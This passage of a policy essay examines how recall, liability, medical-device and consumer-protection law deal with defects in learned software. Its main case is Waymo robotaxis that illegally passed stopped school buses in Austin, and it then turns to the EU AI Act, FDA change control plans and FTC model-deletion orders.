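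Waymo began installing a fix on November 5 and reported that every affected car had it by November 17. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall on December 10, more than three weeks after finishing the repair. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions.

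This looks like successful locate-and-delete debugging, with a date, a mechanism and a correction. But Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the explanation doesn't match the videos. He points out that many of the cars didn't visibly stop or slow down before passing a bus, whereas the recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off again. If he is right, Waymo fixed one cause of the failure and left others in place.

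### Violations after the remedy

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On November 20, the district's lawyers complained to Waymo about 19 violations. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes their letter, in which they stress that five of the violations happened after Waymo said on November 5 that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the remedy, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may not have had it yet.

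Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot for four hours of tests with seven school buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, two or three more violations followed, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January. Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by early March.

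The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had paused, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix.

Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Koopman quotes him as saying that about 98 percent of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester. It is reasonable to treat the fleet as one driver in this comparison, since the cars run the same software, but its 200 cars together meet far more buses than any person does.

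Koopman divides 24 violations by Waymo's roughly 200 cars in Austin to get 12 percent, compared with about 1 percent for human drivers. That probably exaggerates the gap, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. Waymo believed that its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Settling the disagreement would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

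NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. In the same letter, NHTSA included questions suited to mechanical parts such as brake hoses. Waymo had to identify the "failure mechanism" and state whether any modified component was interchangeable with earlier versions. It also had to explain the software's decision in each incident.

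On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

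The cars did not necessarily get worse just because most incidents came after the remedy. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six. Then 60 percent would have come after the remedy, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 5. Unlike NHTSA's figures, Austin's are mostly from the earlier period, with 19 violations by November 20 and only six more by March. NHTSA has therefore probably counted many incidents that Austin did not ticket.

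Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). It also favours further talks on how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time. Waymo's statement and NHTSA's can both be true, because the first remedy may have reduced the violations without ending them, and later updates may have done more.

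### The car that asked for help

At least one violation after the remedy had a different immediate cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, the car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed it.

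An investigator could fault the worker's wrong answer, the Waymo designers' decision to let that answer send the car past an extended stop arm, or the car's need to request help, perhaps because its software could not reliably interpret the lights. Changing any of these might have prevented the violation, which fits Cook's argument about accidents. The November remedy concerned how the software balanced blocking a bus against waiting for it, so it would not have corrected the worker's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

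### Which parts of the system are learned

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" models whose abilities the company transfers to smaller models that run in the car. There, a generative model proposes paths that the car could follow, and a separate layer checks them. In a later post, Waymo (2026) rejects designs in which a single network turns raw pixels into steering commands, because people find it hard to understand how such a network decides. Waymo calls its own checking layer "AI-based", so that layer may be partly learned too. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button.

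The recall report is hard to match to this outline. It describes a changed "method for predicting the intended behavior" of other road users, which could be a retrained network, a new program or both. The remedy could also be a rule or new weights. In December, Waymo recorded Austin's buses under various light patterns. It may have done so to give a learned recogniser more examples, but engineers also collect recordings for tests.

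In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suspects that Waymo's increasing use of machine learning is involved, because a stop sign on the side of a bus is rare and has its own rules. But he adds that nobody outside the company knows whether this contributed. The school bus case therefore doesn't prove that a learned behaviour survived a patch. It is better evidence of a problem for regulators, who still could not tell whether the behaviour had stopped after they had a named cause and a completed remedy.

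### Restricting the car instead of repairing it

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from driving in places and at times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. It recalled 3,791 vehicles while it was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

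The restriction, which resembles what Austin had asked for, protects passengers even if no one understands why the car drove into the water. Koopman proposes the same approach for school buses, treating them as outside the conditions the cars can handle until Waymo proves otherwise. His standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every situation. This is stricter than comparing average crash rates, because a good record on motorways can't make up for a bad one around school buses.

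Under recall law, such a restriction is a stopgap. When NHTSA acknowledged the flood recall, it listed "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to send the description of the remedy that the regulations require. The agency can examine behaviour more broadly when it opens an inquiry. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA then began examining whether the car had driven cautiously enough for a street with children and double-parked cars, which a car could fail to do even with every component working as designed.

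### Corrective action under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 20, a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must act immediately if it has reason to think that a high-risk system doesn't conform to the Act. It must bring the system into conformity, which may require diagnosing the problem, or else withdraw, disable or recall it, without needing a diagnosis.

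Many of the requirements concern how the provider works. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, keep records and monitor the system after release. Other requirements concern how the system behaves. For example, the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and a hiring tool could fall short of that accuracy without having an identifiable fault.

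Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused the harm or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The provider has to link the harm to the system as a whole, but doesn't need to know which part was responsible.

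The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for neural networks because engineers who retrain a model and discard the old weights lose the best means of reproducing the failure. Anthropic's investigators could restart Claude from the middle of an incident only because they still had the model and the record.

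The Act's duties start at different times. Since August 2, 2025, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. Under the Act as passed, the duties for most high-risk systems, including those in Articles 20 and 73, were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not propose postponing the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

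These duties would not apply directly to a robotaxi in Europe, because the Act mostly leaves road vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules.

### What counts as a defect when software keeps learning

Corrective action protects future users, while liability law decides who pays for harm that has already happened. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires.

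Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under the directive's preamble, people may expect manufacturers to design software that doesn't develop hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

Traditionally, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Under the new directive, it can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. For example, an insulin pump that adapts its doses to its user might learn, after six months, to give a dangerous one. If the learning software was under the maker's control, the maker can't escape liability merely by proving that the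 pump was safe when sold.

The injured person still has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't need to find the responsible weights. If the maker withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the pump was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume whichever of these she has shown to be likely. According to the preamble, a claimant in an AI case doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make her case hard to prove. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

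The directive leaves open whether a program with a low error rate is defective when it makes an error. Suppose a diagnostic program misses 5 percent of tumours and specialists miss 10 percent. The program has failed a patient whose tumour it misses, but it is unclear whether she was entitled to expect a program that would have found it. A court could compare the program with specialists, with other programs, or with the accuracy its maker advertised. It can't call the program defective solely because a better version came out later.

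### Approving the update procedure in advance

A manufacturer that sells medical devices in the United States normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Regularly retraining a model to improve it could therefore require repeated applications. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan describing future changes and how the manufacturer will make them. The manufacturer can then release those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

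The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan for changing AI software into three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how one might affect another.

Suppose a company sells a program that finds fractures in X-rays and plans to retrain it on images from new hospitals. Its plan might permit a release only if the new version finds at least 92 percent of the fractures in a sealed test set and correctly clears at least 88 percent of the healthy bones. If a version meets both thresholds, the company can release it even though nobody at the FDA has examined its weights. The company can't release a version that finds only 91 percent of the fractures, whether or not its engineers can explain the shortfall.

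A new version could pass both of the procedure's thresholds and still miss fractures that the old one found, because average scores don't show these negative flips. The FDA could ask for separate minimums for each type of scanner or group of patients, but a plan can't include tests for failures that nobody has anticipated.

The EU AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, but changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and the original assessment covered them. US car safety law requires no comparable approval, since manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major software changes, but Waymo chose the criteria and judges for itself whether a release meets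 them.

### Orders to delete a whole model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has moved furthest from repairing individual parts by requiring companies to delete whole models. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over allegations that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos it should not have kept and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data that a weight-loss app had collected without proper parental consent.

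These orders were based on how the companies had obtained or kept the data, so nobody had to show that the models gave wrong answers. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to regulating a model's behaviour, because the company's facial recognition system had falsely matched customers to suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use such systems for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them.

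Deleting a model avoids the difficulty of proving that it has forgotten unlawful data. If a company deletes only the unlawful photos, the weights may still hold what the network learned from them. If it applies an unlearning method, a later owner may be able to recover the knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with supposedly forgotten facts. Destroying every copy of the weights removes that knowledge, along with everything useful the model learned. Such an order is easier to justify for a photo app than for a language model that millions of people use and that was very expensive to train, especially if the unlawful data was a tiny share of the total. The order also needs to cover models trained on the deleted model's outputs, since they can inherit its behaviour.

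The five regimes differ in what they regulate:

| Regime | What brings it into play | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | A safety defect | A part on the form, but often a behaviour in practice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Non-conformity or a serious incident | A development process, with some requirements on behaviour |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product | The behaviour of the whole product |
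| FDA change control plans | A planned update | A development process that includes minimum rates |
| FTC deletion orders | Unlawful data practices or harmful use | How a company got its data or used the system |

### Why defect law is still useful

A neural network could be defective in the legal sense even if nobody can point to a faulty weight. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that collapsed, General Motors blamed owners for overloading their trucks. The appeals court held that the government could establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal operation, including foreseeable overloading, without identifying an engineering or manufacturing fault. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a robotaxi fleet that keeps passing school buses, whatever the cause.

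Under this arrangement, the manufacturer has to find the mechanism. Waymo has the logs, the old software and the engineers, while a school district has some video. If the district had to prove which part of the software had failed before anyone could be held responsible, a company could avoid responsibility by building a system nobody understands. The EU's presumptions of defect have a similar effect in court. Both approaches hold someone responsible for the failure without assuming it has a single cause.

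A process rule can't fully replace a standard based on observed failures, because a company could follow an approved procedure exactly and still release a car that endangers children. Process rules are more useful before a release, when there are no failures to count.

The weaker half of defect law is how it defines a remedy. A regulator can check a brake hose recall by counting the new hoses, but installing new software on every car is poor evidence that a behaviour has stopped. The regulator could instead set a maximum violation rate and keep the recall open until the manufacturer shows that the fleet meets it. If the limit were one violation per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation would give 95 percent confidence that the fleet was below it. The encounters would have to include a representative range of buses, streets and light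 conditions, and another major update would require new evidence.

By that measure, Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is incomplete without the number of encounters. Citations also depend on somebody recording the violation. Austin's buses have cameras, but Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a car pass. A regulator would therefore need the fleet's own recordings of every encounter with a stopped bus, including those that nobody reported.
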